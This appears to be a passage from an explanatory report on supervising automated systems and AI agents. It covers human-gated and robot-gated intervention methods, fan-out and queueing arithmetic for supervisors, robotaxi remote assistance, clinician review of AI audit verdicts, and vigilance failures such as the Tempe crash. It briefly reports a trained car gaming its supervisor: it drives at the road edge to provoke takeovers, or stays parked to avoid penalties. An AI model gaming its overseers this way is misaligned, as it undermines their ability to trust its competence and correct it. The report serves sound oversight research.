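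The method depends on the expert watching the whole time and reacting fast enough. Kelly and colleagues exclude tasks where a person cannot quickly recognise and respond to danger.

### ThriftyDAgger: the robot calls

In *ThriftyDAgger*, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) objected that constant watching is a heavy burden and becomes impractical when a few people supervise many robots. Their method is robot-gated, meaning the robot runs alone and calls the supervisor when either of two estimates is high.

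The first estimate is novelty. The system trains several policies on different samples of the supervisor's data and measures how much their proposed actions vary. Wide variation suggests that the situation is unlike anything in the data. The second estimate is risk, calculated as 1 − Q, where Q is a learned estimate of the robot's chance of reaching its goal from its current position, with later success counting for less. Novelty alone would miss familiar situations that leave little room for error, such as moving a fork close to someone's mouth.

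The rules for calling the supervisor and returning control are:

Call if Novelty(s) > δ_h or Risk(s) > β_h

Return control if ‖a_robot − a_human‖² < δ_r and Risk(s) < β_r

The second rule compares the action the robot would take with the one the supervisor is taking. The risk threshold for returning control to the robot (β_r) is lower than the threshold for calling the supervisor (β_h), which stops control from switching rapidly back and forth.

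The supervisor sets a budget α, the share of time steps at which she is willing to receive a call, instead of tuning these thresholds by hand. The system then sets δ_h and β_h at the (1 − α) quantiles of the novelty and risk values, respectively, in the states the robot has already visited. With a budget of 1 per cent, the robot calls when either value is higher than in 99 per cent of those states. Because either value is enough, between 1 and 2 per cent of the past states would have triggered a call, depending on how often both values exceed their thresholds in the same state.

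With a budget of this kind, the robot calls a person at the moments that seem to need one most, but the remaining moments may still be unsafe. A reckless robot and a nearly perfect one would make about the same number of calls, because each robot's threshold is set to fit the budget. Under the asking rule for software agents in the previous section, the reckless one would make many more calls than the nearly perfect one.

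Hoque and colleagues measure the burden on the supervisor as:

B = C × (L + I)

The supervisor's time is counted as C × (L + I), where C is the number of calls, L is the time lost in switching control to the supervisor and back, and I is the average length of an intervention. Five calls, each with 10 steps of switching and 20 steps of intervention, would take 150 steps. The formula leaves out time spent watching because the supervisor is free between calls. In a study, ten users each supervised three simulated robots while doing a separate concentration task. Compared with the next-best algorithm, ThriftyDAgger improved performance by 58 per cent on the concentration task and 80 per cent on the robots' task.

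### Trial without Error: a classifier learns to block

HG-DAgger and ThriftyDAgger teach a robot how to do its task. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had the narrower aim of getting an agent through reinforcement learning without a single catastrophe. A person watched an agent play Atari games and blocked any action that would have led to an event the researchers had defined as catastrophic. The system then trained a classifier to imitate the person's decisions, so that it could take over the blocking from the person.

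The person supervised for four hours. When the class of catastrophes was simple, the scheme prevented all of them without affecting what the agent learned. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent failed because of catastrophic forgetting, in which new training erases an earlier lesson. Once an agent learns to avoid a disaster, it no longer encounters that disaster in training and may later lose that behavior.

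Saunders and colleagues concluded that their implementation would not scale to more challenging environments because it required too much human labour. As a hypothetical example, if a classifier needs 500 examples of dangerous actions and one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a person must watch about 500,000 actions, which takes about 139 hours at one action per second. A safer agent requires more watching because its dangerous actions are rarer. If only one action in 10,000 is dangerous, collecting the same 500 examples takes ten times as long.

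Once the person leaves, nobody catches what the classifier misses, so the four-hour result is encouraging mainly for dangers that are easy to recognise.

### HAIM-DRL: learning to drive from takeovers

Later methods used takeovers to guide reinforcement learning. One of them, *HAIM-DRL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024), trains a self-driving car without a reward function, because it is hard to write one that covers everything a good driver does. When the supervisor takes over, training raises the estimated value of her action and lowers that of the action she overrode. If she does nothing, the system treats the car's action as acceptable.

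One driver with seven years' experience supervised a car in the MetaDrive simulator for about 65 minutes. The researchers then tested the policy without supervision on roads it had not seen, and compared it with other methods:

| Method | Learned from | Safety violations in training | Success on new roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAIM-DRL | Live takeovers | 30 | 85% |
| HACO | Live takeovers | 30 | 83% |
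| IWR | Recordings, then takeovers | 70 | 61% |
| HG-DAgger | Recordings, then takeovers | 36 | 4% |
| SAC with penalties | Trial and error | 2,780 | 83% |
| PPO with penalties | Trial and error | 27,510 | 67% |
| Behavioural cloning | Recordings | – | 1% |

The supervisor mainly made training safer and shorter. SAC, a standard reinforcement-learning method, reached almost the same success rate, but it needed a million steps instead of 30,000 and had about 90 times as many violations. The two-point lead over HACO, an earlier takeover method, is well within the variation between runs. The trained car was far from safe, with 0.76 violations per test drive compared with 0.03 for the human expert.

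HG-DAgger's 4 per cent is poor compared with the 2018 results, although the researchers ran it only once. Huang and colleagues attribute the failure to the small number of corrections among tens of thousands of ordinary recorded actions. IWR, which gives corrections extra weight in training, did much better from the same starting data.

The researchers also found that a car can learn to exploit its supervisor. HAIM-DRL normally applies a penalty when the car causes a takeover. When they removed this penalty, the car drove straight at the edge of the road, because the expert would then take over and her actions carried a high value. It completed only 2 per cent of its tests.

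The cost has to be designed carefully too. HAIM-DRL bases it on the angle θ between the car's action and the expert's, treating each action as a vector of steering and acceleration:

Cost = 1 − cos θ

The penalty is 0 if the two actions point the same way and 2 if they are opposite, and it applies only at the first step of a takeover. When the researchers used a flat penalty of 1 per takeover instead, the car learned to stay parked at its starting point. They suspect that badly timed takeovers caused this, but parking also avoids the penalty, since a stationary car gives the expert no reason to step in. A low intervention count is therefore poor evidence of competence unless the machine is also completing its task.

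Success also fell, to 40 per cent, when the supervisor stepped in less often and for longer. Each of these variants ran only once, so the exact figures could easily change, but the failures are clear enough.

### Sirius: fewer interventions, the same watching

A robot can also keep learning after it starts work. *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) describes Sirius, a system in which a robot arm does its job while an operator watches and takes over when needed. Training runs at the same time, and each new policy replaces the last.

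Sirius uses the timing of an intervention as well as its content. It divides the data into four classes: initial demonstrations, interventions, ordinary robot actions, and the 15 robot actions before each intervention. Those 15 actions cover about two seconds, the operator's average reaction time, so they probably include the mistake that prompted her to step in. Each sample in class c then receives the weight:

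w(c) = P*(c) / P(c)

P(c) is class c's actual share of the data, and P*(c) is the share the designers want it to have. Sirius sets P* to one half for interventions and zero for the actions just before them. Demonstrations keep their actual share, and ordinary robot actions make up the rest. Suppose interventions are 10 per cent of the data, the actions before them 5 per cent, demonstrations 15 per cent and ordinary actions 70 per cent. Each intervention sample has a weight of P*/P = 0.5 / 0.1 = 5, and each ordinary action has a weight of 0.35 / 0.7 = 0.5.

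The researchers tested Sirius on two simulated tasks, including fitting a nut onto a peg, and two real ones, inserting gears and packing a coffee pod. They compared it with the imitation-learning method BC-RNN, the reinforcement-learning method IQL, and IWR. After three rounds, Sirius had the highest success rate on all four tasks. Its reported gain over the best existing methods was 8 per cent in simulation and 27 per cent on real hardware, though the hardware figure comes from one training run per method and 32 trials of each policy.

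Another of their tests supports the idea that corrections are especially valuable data. In the two simulated tasks, the researchers capped the memory at 500 recorded runs and discarded the runs with the fewest interventions first. This left 15 per cent of the data in one task and 30 per cent in the other, but the policy trained on what remained did at least as well as one trained on everything. Discarding the runs with the most interventions first worked less well.

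The operator also had to supply a smaller share of the actions from round to round, which Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues report as a reduction in human workload. But they acknowledge that the operator still had to watch the robot constantly, and that the share of interventions is a simplistic measure of workload. They used only one operator per task.

Suppose a robot works for an hour, and retraining cuts the time the operator spends controlling it from twenty minutes to two. If she decides when to step in, she must still watch for the full hour, because she cannot predict which two minutes will need her. If the robot calls her instead, she may need only two minutes plus the time spent switching tasks, provided it calls whenever it should. In HAIM-DRL, likewise, the expert controlled 26 per cent of the steps but watched all of them.

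### Software that does the watching

More recent work tries to reduce the watching itself. Xue, An and Yan, in *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, add a second model, the gating agent, which monitors the learner and calls a person. It estimates the long-term value of each choice and follows the rule:

Call the person if Q(s, 1) > Q(s, 0)

Q(s, 1) is the estimated value of human control in state s, and Q(s, 0) is the estimated value of letting the learner continue. After each call, the person takes control for a fixed number of steps, then says whether the call was warranted and whether this stretch of driving went better than their previous one. The gating agent trains on both answers. The learner receives a penalty of 1 for the action before each call. It does not copy the person's driving, so it does not learn a clumsy supervisor's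 bad habits.

Xue and colleagues tested the new method in MetaDrive with students who had little or no experience of the simulator, and added random delays to the controls. Unusually, they counted the steps a person spent watching as well as those spent driving. The new method needed a person for 7,900 of 20,000 steps. PVP and RLIF, two methods in which the person decides when to step in, needed one for all 20,000. On a five-point scale, participants rated the concentration the new method required at 1.6, against 4.5 for PVP and 4.7 for RLIF.

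Training was slightly safer too, with a total safety cost of 51, compared with 64 and 63 for the other two methods. The resulting drivers were still poor. The new method completed 40 per cent of its test drives, compared with 17 per cent for PVP and 19 per cent for RLIF, but its safety cost per test drive was higher than RLIF's (5.8 against 3.9). These results are good evidence that a gating model can reduce how much a supervisor has to watch, but they come only from a simulator, where a missed call for help harms nobody.

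AutoSERL removes the person from routine corrections altogether. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, studied when operators stepped in while training robot arms with HIL-SERL, a leading system that relies on human corrections. They then replaced those corrections with rules based on one recorded demonstration:

- If the arm strays more than 2 centimetres from a moving section of the recorded path, the system guides it back, but only to a point further along the path.
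- If the arm gets stuck near the object, the system moves it to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration.
- Once the policy completes the task with fewer than ten automatic interventions, the system switches them off.

The last rule prevents the policy from depending on help. In a drawer-opening task without it, performance peaked and then declined.

AutoSERL succeeded in all 50 trials on each of six tasks, such as inserting a USB plug and hanging a spoon on a hook. HIL-SERL achieved the same success rate, but its training took longer on three tasks, equally long on two and less time on one. Hanging the spoon took 35 minutes of training with AutoSERL and 70 with HIL-SERL. AutoSERL still needed a person to record the demonstration, choose the recovery points and label which attempts succeeded. In the main tests, the objects started in the same positions each time. Liu, Yu and colleagues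 acknowledge that one demonstration cannot cover tasks that can fail in many ways.

That limitation showed when another team used AutoSERL as a baseline on five real tasks, including folding a towel and wiping a whiteboard (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026, *UniIntervene++*). People had to control the arm for 14 per cent of the training steps on average, and for 34 per cent in towel folding. In one attempt to move a ring, the gripper missed the ring, and AutoSERL returned the arm to the recorded path and carried on without it.

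UniIntervene++ learns when to intervene while the robot is learning its task. At each decision point, a scheduler chooses between letting the robot's policy act, steering the arm towards a successful demonstration, and running a programmed routine that can, for example, reopen the gripper and try again. The scheduler picks the available option with the highest estimated value, after subtracting a penalty for assistance. The system also sets aside periods when the policy must act unaided, because constant help could hide how much the policy has improved. In the ring task, the policy's share of control rose from 36 to 91 per cent during training.

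The results across the five tasks were:

| Method | Success after training | Training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| UniIntervene++ | 89.7% | 0.8% |
| HIL-SERL | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| UniIntervene (earlier version) | 83.7% | 18.8% |
| AutoSERL | 73.7% | 14.3% |

The lead in success is 18 completed attempts out of 300. The drop in human control is much larger, but the robot did not need correspondingly less help. Some form of intervention was still in effect for 56 per cent of all training steps, and software carried out nearly all of it.

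The 0.8 per cent also counts only the steps when a person controlled the arm, not the time someone spent watching it. Lin and colleagues keep human takeover as a safety backstop, which people used mainly early in training, when the policy could still enter unsafe states. The scheduler cannot call for a takeover, so a person has to notice the danger unprompted. In the ring task, a person controlled the arm for 0.3 per cent of the steps in a 131-minute run, or roughly 24 seconds.

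## How many systems one person can supervise

A supervisor whose robot alerts her when it needs intervention can attend to other robots between alerts. The number she can supervise depends on how often each robot alerts her, how long she takes to handle each alert, and how long an alert can safely wait.

### Fan-out

Fan-out is roboticists' term for the number of systems one operator can handle. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich introduced the measure in the early 2000s, and Jacob Crandall and Missy Cummings later worked on refining it. It combines neglect time, which is how long a system keeps working acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long the operator then needs to set it going again.

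Fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a robot runs alone for 27 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of help, the fan-out is 27 / 3 + 1 = 10. While one robot runs alone, the operator has time to help nine others.

That schedule fills every minute of her day, and it works only if the robots need help at different times. If two need help at once, one has to wait. Switching also takes time, because she has to find out where a robot is and what it was doing before she can help. Suppose each request involves a minute of switching and an average wait of two minutes. Adding both to the interaction time gives 27 / (3 + 1 + 2) + 1 = 5.5, so she can serve five robots instead of ten. The basic formula leaves out both delays, so it is best read as an upper limit.

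### Calls that arrive at random

Software agents also call for help at irregular intervals. Suppose one supervisor covers forty agents, each taking 30 actions an hour, and the trigger escalates 1 per cent of those actions. She receives, on average, 40 × 30 × 0.01 = 12 calls an hour. If each call takes three minutes, she is busy for 36 minutes of every hour, or 60 per cent of the time.

She has 24 minutes to spare, but calls still queue because some arrive close together. The standard queueing model assumes that calls arrive at random and independently, and that handling times vary, with many short calls and a few long ones. If ρ is the share of time she is busy, then:

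Average wait = ρ / (1 − ρ) × average handling time

In this case the average wait is 0.6 / 0.4 × 3 = 4.5 minutes. The wait rises much faster than the workload:

| Actions escalated | Calls per hour | Supervisor busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 6 | 30% | 1.3 minutes |
| 1% | 12 | 60% | 4.5 minutes |
| 1.5% | 18 | 90% | 27 minutes |
| 2% | 24 | 120% | Grows without limit |

At 2 per cent, each hour brings the supervisor 72 minutes of work. The backlog grows by about four calls an hour, so an eight-hour shift ends with around 32 calls unanswered. If agents stop work while they wait, the queue eventually stops growing, because a stopped agent makes no new calls. But each call then waits around 20 minutes, and the forty agents get about a fifth less done.

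Fan-out alone would give a more optimistic answer. At 1 per cent, each agent calls once every 200 minutes on average, so the formula gives 200 / 3 + 1, or about 67 agents. With 67 agents, the supervisor would have no spare time, and in the queueing model the wait would grow without limit.

The average also doesn't show how long some calls wait. Suppose each agent is designed to call the supervisor, give her ten minutes to object, and then go ahead without her. With forty agents and 1 per cent escalated, about one call in six would pass that deadline before she opened it, and about one in four before she finished dealing with it.

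Supervisors who share a queue can respond faster. If two of them cover eighty agents, each is still busy 60 per cent of the time, but the average wait falls from 4.5 minutes to 1.7 because either can take a call while the other is occupied. Reducing false alarms helps more. The first stage of Claude Code's auto mode flagged 8.5 per cent of harmless actions. At that rate, these forty agents would send a person about 100 calls an hour, enough work for at least five supervisors.

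### Remote assistance for driverless cars

Driverless-vehicle companies already run this kind of operation on public roads. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven of them how their remote staff help vehicles. All seven replied by letter, including Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks.

The robotaxi company Waymo reported in *Advice, not control* (2026) that, as of 17 February, it had 3,000 vehicles and about 70 remote assistance staff on duty worldwide at any time, or one person for about 43 vehicles. Each person probably covers fewer than 43 moving cars, because the fleet presumably includes cars that are charging or parked. Waymo treats its actual operator-to-vehicle ratio as confidential. The company also reported more than 400,000 rides a week, or roughly 34 for each hour that a staff member is on duty.

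Waymo's letter describes a shared queue in which nobody watches a particular car. When a car meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a request to an available person with the right certification, who answers and returns to the pool. The average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds". The car keeps driving in the meantime, and Waymo says the car resolves the vast majority of requests itself before anyone replies.

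The companies differ in what they let remote staff do. The table combines their letters with signal delays from *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, which compiled the delays from the letters and follow-up correspondence.

| Company | What remote staff may do | One-way signal delay |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer questions and suggest paths | 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from the Philippines |
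| Tesla | Advise, change the path, nudge the car and, as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 mph | Undisclosed |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it |
| May Mobility | Approve or suggest moves outside the car's pre-approved behaviour | 100–140 ms |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 ms |
| Zoox | Assess the scene and suggest a path | 333 ms at worst |
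| Aurora | Give trucks information and advice | Undisclosed |

Waymo's staff can only advise its cars, with one exception. Specially trained US staff can prompt a stopped car to move off a high-speed road at 2 mph, although by February nobody had used this tool outside training. Tesla's staff can take direct control only when the car is stopped or nearly stopped, and only after other options have failed.

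The signal delay includes only transmission time. Markey's office cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but the office found no research or federal standard that sets a limit for remote advice. For advice, the delay matters less than the seconds a person needs to understand the scene, provided the car can keep itself safe until the answer arrives. Aurora requires its trucks to carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if nobody responds.

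Waymo's ratio of cars to staff is weak evidence of how many cars one person could protect from a crash. Waymo's staff do not watch for danger, and the car can reject their suggestions, so they have less power than a supervisor on the loop. The company can assign many cars to each person because it relies on the cars to avoid collisions.

This division of labour depends on the car recognising bad advice. In at least one case, according to Markey's office, the National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo vehicle illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

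Outsiders also cannot tell how close the staff are to their limit, because all seven companies refused to disclose how often people help their vehicles. Without that figure, nobody can work out the neglect time, and 70 people could be busy for a tenth of their shift or nearly all of it. Waymo says that requests per mile have fallen as its software has improved, which would let each person cover more cars, but it gives no numbers. Motional reports that unusual static obstacles fell from about 90 per cent of remote interactions in 2022 to about 6 per cent. This cause of calls has become less common relative to the others, but the percentages do not show how many calls remain.

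### When everything calls at once

The queueing model assumes that agents call independently of one another. But agents often share software, tools and surroundings, so a single fault can make many of them call at once. If the login service that all forty agents use breaks, the supervisor receives forty calls within minutes, which take two hours to handle. The average call waits nearly an hour, and the last waits almost two. Ordinary calls keep arriving too and normally leave her only 24 spare minutes an hour, so she would need about five hours to clear the extra work. Such an event would barely change her average workload for the month, so a staffing plan based on averages would not reveal the problem.

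On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across the city. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation before proceeding. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and a spike in requests created a backlog. The delayed responses added to congestion on already overloaded streets.

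San Francisco's county transportation authority (SFCTA) reported that Waymo apologised at a later city hearing and said the surge had also delayed answers on its hotline for emergency crews. At least three of the company's cars got in the way of emergency crews. An ambulance lost 40 minutes, and cars obstructed fire crews heading to two fires, one of them the original fire at the power company PG&E. Stopping to wait for advice may keep a car's passengers safe but still block an ambulance.

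Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the episode looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The queueing arithmetic at least partly supports this view, because each request may have been reasonable by itself, but the company did not have enough people to answer them all at once.

Such events can also make each call harder to resolve. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to move particular cars before they could free the rest. That is difficult if the system treats every car as a separate case. Handling time then rises along with the number of calls, and both add to the backlog.

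A company can prepare by keeping staff in reserve or by reducing the number of systems that might need help. Zoox wrote to Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are in real time, and can bring in more people, transfer sessions to another centre or make fewer robotaxis available. A supervisor of software agents could pause the agents that depend on the broken login service. Her software could also group their forty alerts into one, so she spends three minutes on a single decision, but a mistake would then affect all forty agents.

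Missy Cummings, whose work on fan-out appears above, argued that the San Francisco blackout shows a need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote operations (*Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Insurance Journal, 2025).

### How much work people have to review

So far the escalation rate has been a given. An organisation can also start from the reliability it needs and work out how much a person must review to reach it. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, do this for AI agents that audit medical records. An agent might have to decide, for example, whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It returns a verdict and states how confident it is. Verdicts at or above a confidence threshold go through automatically, and the rest go to a clinician. The reliability of the whole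 arrangement is:

Reliability = share accepted × accuracy of accepted verdicts + share reviewed × reviewers' success rate

The researchers ran 16 agents on 750 cases. They used half the cases to choose each agent's threshold and the other half to test it. An agent and its reviewers passed at a target of 76 per cent if the low end of their estimated reliability (a 95 per cent confidence bound) reached the target.

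Two agents with nearly equal accuracy needed different amounts of review. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8 per cent of the cases used to set the thresholds, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5 per cent. On the test cases, GPT-5.4 met the target when people reviewed 39.2 per cent of its verdicts, and Sonnet 5 met it when they reviewed 29.6 per cent. If each review took ten minutes, 1,000 audits would require about 65 hours of clinicians' time with GPT-5.4 and 49 with Sonnet 5.

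Sonnet 5 needed less review because its stated confidence was a better guide to its mistakes. It was more confident in a correct verdict than in a wrong one in about 68 per cent of pairs, compared with 60 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 50 per cent expected by chance. Its unreviewed verdicts were therefore more accurate, at about 84 per cent against 78 per cent for GPT-5.4. Across all 16 agents, accuracy was almost unrelated to how well confidence separated correct verdicts from wrong ones, so a buyer cannot tell from an accuracy score how much review an agent will need.

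The direction of the gap between the two agents matters more than its exact size. An agent that uses only a few confidence values offers only a few possible thresholds, and the nearest usable one may send far too many cases to reviewers. Gemini 3.1 Pro used five values and could meet the target only by sending every case to a person. Qwen-3.7-Plus was as accurate as MiniMax-M3 and ranked its own answers better, but it needed review of 61.9 per cent of its cases, against 33.9 per cent for MiniMax-M3, because its threshold overshot the target by 11 points. A threshold that is too low sends too few cases to reviewers. GLM-5.2 needed review of only 10.9 per cent of its cases and reached an estimated 76.2 per cent, but it failed because the lower bound was 72.5.

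No clinician reviewed the escalated cases, so Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would resolve 90 per cent of them correctly. That may be too high, because the threshold is meant to send reviewers the harder cases. The team calculated that reviewers would have to resolve at least 68 per cent correctly for the arrangement with Sonnet 5 to pass, and at least 81 per cent for the one with GPT-5.4.

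The assumption also limits what review can achieve, because reviewers who are right 90 per cent of the time cannot raise overall accuracy above 90 per cent when the accepted verdicts are less accurate than that. At a target of 85 per cent, every agent needed people to review more than 90 per cent of its work, partly because the researchers chose thresholds with a five-point safety margin, so a target of 85 meant aiming for 90. Even so, a modest rise in the required reliability can mean that people have to review nearly all of an agent's work instead of checking it occasionally.

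### What supervision costs

Supervising an agent can cost more than running it. The consulting firm McKinsey estimates in *Where AI agents pay off* (2026) that human oversight accounts for 70 to 75 per cent of the variable running costs of an agent doing a customer-service task in banking, and payments for the underlying model for 20 to 25 per cent. These percentages exclude fixed costs such as infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent. Model costs are significant for tasks like writing code. McKinsey describes no sample or method, so the estimate is better treated as the firm's judgement about one kind of work than as a measurement.

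If the estimate is roughly right, halving the price of the model would cut variable costs by 10 to 12 per cent, while halving the time spent on oversight would cut them by 35 to 37 per cent. McKinsey therefore advises companies to redesign their workflows so that fewer cases need human review and each review is simpler. Cutting reviews saves money only if the system can safely handle the cases that people no longer review.

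An agent can still save money when oversight makes up a high share of its cost. In McKinsey's illustration of opening a bank account, the total cost per customer falls from about $50–150 to $10–30, even with two to four teams of people providing oversight. For customer onboarding, McKinsey expects risk and functional experts to review 10 to 20 per cent of runs. The medical audits are a different task, but the agents that met the 76 per cent target without sending everything to a person needed 21 to 68 per cent of their work reviewed. A bank whose agents needed that much checking would save considerably less.

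## What has to happen for an intervention to succeed

Calling the right person about the right action does not stop it. Once the supervisor is available, an intervention still has five steps:

1. She notices that something needs her attention.
2. She understands what the system is doing and what will happen next.
3. She decides whether to intervene, and how.
4. She acts, for example by pressing a stop button or turning a steering wheel.
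5. The intervention takes effect on the machine.

All five have to finish before the harm becomes irreversible. If T is the time between the first sign of danger and that moment, the condition is:

t(notice) + t(understand) + t(decide) + t(act) + t(take effect) < T

A supervisor can understand a situation and decide quickly when one response is nearly always safe. For example, a driver can brake for a shape in the road before she knows what it is. A supervisor needs longer when both intervening and doing nothing could do harm, as when an air-defence crew sees an unknown object heading towards them.

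### A time budget

If the file agent announces that it will delete a folder in ten minutes unless the administrator objects, the administrator has much more time to intervene than a driver supervising an automated car that is travelling at 44 mph and is four seconds away from a pedestrian.

| Step | File agent | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 3 min | 0.8 s |
| Understand | 2 min | 0.6 s |
| Decide | 1 min | 0.3 s |
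| Act | 0.5 min | 0.4 s |
| Take effect | 0.5 min | 1.1 s |
| **Total** | **7 min** | **3.2 s** |
| **Time available** | **10 min** | **4 s** |

These times are invented, except for the car's 1.1 seconds. That figure is based on the braking rate of 0.92 g in the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). At that rate, a car doing 44 mph needs about 70 feet to stop. Without braking, it would cover that distance in 1.1 seconds.

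Both interventions succeed, but with little time to spare. If the administrator spends four minutes on another agent's call before she sees the message, the folder is gone. If the driver glances at a screen for one second, the car reaches the pedestrian before it stops.

Designers can often gain more by increasing T than by asking the supervisor to be quicker. The simplest way is to lengthen the delay before the action, but they can also have the agent act in stages. If the agent deletes 1,000 files in batches of 50, with five minutes between batches, an administrator who stops it seven minutes after the first deletion loses 100 files instead of 1,000. An undo function such as the thirty-day bin increases T the most, provided somebody notices the files are missing.

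A car can slow down when its software is unsure, although a moving car cannot pause for ten minutes and nobody can undo a collision. At 22 mph, the car in the example would take eight seconds to cover the same distance and would need a quarter of the room to stop. The driver's slack would grow from 0.8 seconds to more than five.

### Noticing

Research on vigilance began because wartime radar operators missed signals during long watches. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published a study using a laboratory version of their task. Participants watched a pointer move round a blank dial, one step a second, and pressed a key whenever it jumped twice the usual distance. This happened 12 times in each half-hour, or about once in 150 steps. Participants missed about 15 per cent of the double jumps in the first half-hour of a two-hour session, and more than a quarter in each half-hour after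 that.

Mackworth's participants had no other task and knew exactly what to look for. A person who watches a software agent has to recognise many kinds of danger, and the dangerous actions are probably much rarer than one in 150. Unlike them, though, she can reread a line in a log.

In "Ironies of Automation", Lisanne Bainbridge used findings like Mackworth's to argue that after about half an hour, even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a source where little happens. The paper is about industrial control rooms and reports no new experiment. She pointed out that designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, then rely on a person to catch the automation's failures. Adding an alarm means the person no longer has to watch constantly, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working.

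To intervene, a supervisor has to notice that the automation has failed, which can be harder when its reliability is constant and the supervisor has other tasks. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers do three jobs in a simple flight simulation. The volunteers tracked a target by hand, managed fuel by hand, and monitored an automated system that dealt with faults on the engine gauges, stepping in when it missed one. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, volunteers caught about 33 per cent of its failures. When its reliability alternated between high and low, they caught about 82 per cent. In a second experiment, volunteers whose only task was to monitor the gauges detected failures well regardless of how reliable the automation was.

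That last result is a problem for a supervisor who is expected to do other work between interventions, because the volunteers stopped checking when they had other work to do. Researchers call this complacency, which means monitoring an automated system too little, usually because it has seldom failed.

### Why reliable systems can be harder to supervise

NTSB cites a 1982 work by Davies and Parasuraman as finding that people are worse at detecting failures when a system rarely fails. The main result of the 1993 experiment does not show this, because the experiment compared steady reliability with changing reliability. A plausible explanation for the 1982 finding is that each uneventful check gives the supervisor a reason to skip the next one, and that she sees too few failures to learn what they look like.

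The number of errors that get past a supervisor depends on both the system's failure rate and the share of errors she catches, so a less reliable system isn't necessarily safer. Suppose an agent gets 1 action in 100 wrong and its supervisor catches 80 per cent of these errors. Two errors in every 1,000 actions get through. A new version makes half as many errors, but she comes to trust it and catches only 30 per cent. Now 3.5 errors per 1,000 actions get through, and the more reliable agent does more damage. If the new version had made a tenth as many errors as the original, only 0.7 per 1,000 would get through, even with the same drop in attention. Complacency can therefore cancel out a modest improvement in reliability, but a large improvement may still be worth having. In both cases, an organisation that assumes the old catch rate will overestimate how much protection its supervisor provides.

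### Understanding after a long absence

A supervisor who notices a problem may still need time to work out what is going on. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris measured this in 1995 using a car-navigation task in which an expert system helped participants. They compared five levels of automation, from none to full, then made the expert system fail so that participants had to decide for themselves. After the failure, people who had worked with full automation took longer to decide and understood the situation less well than people who had worked without it. The loss was smaller when people had kept some control.

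Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from working through a problem to receiving an answer. In *Humanwashing*, a critique of loose talk about humans and loops, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) interpret the "loop" in this research as mainly a loop of information. On that reading, a supervisor can have a working stop button and still be out of the loop because she no longer knows what the system is doing. The experiment suggests that displaying the information on a screen may not be enough, because people understand a situation better when they have had to use the information.

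Bainbridge described how operators in manually controlled plants dealt with the same problem by coming into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. The administrator who gets a message from the file agent has ten minutes for everything, and she may not have looked at that agent's work since Tuesday.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that a supervisor often can't find out why a software agent chose a tool or changed its plan, because the details are dense and scattered across many components. They cite research in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its automated tests. These shortcuts save time, but they fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests miss a fault, which is when supervision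 matters most. Their position paper draws on other people's studies and makes a good case that the older findings should carry over to agents, but it does not measure by how much.

### Tempe, 2018: a failure to notice

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. She was crossing away from a crosswalk. The car was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat who was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and a camera that faced the operator:

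| Seconds before impact | Car | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Travelling at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian, classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Identifies an imminent collision, holds back braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding back | Looks up |
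| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Travelling at 39 mph | Turns the steering wheel |

The software failed first. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. Each time the software reclassified the woman, it discarded the record of her movement, so it could not determine that she was walking into the car's path.

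The human intervention failed at the first step. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to detect the pedestrian and start responding in time to prevent the crash. That estimate is probably cautious, because the investigators appear to have subtracted the full 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop. A braking car takes longer to reach the same point than one travelling at constant speed, so the operator could have started responding about a second later. But when she looked up, only about one second remained for all five steps.

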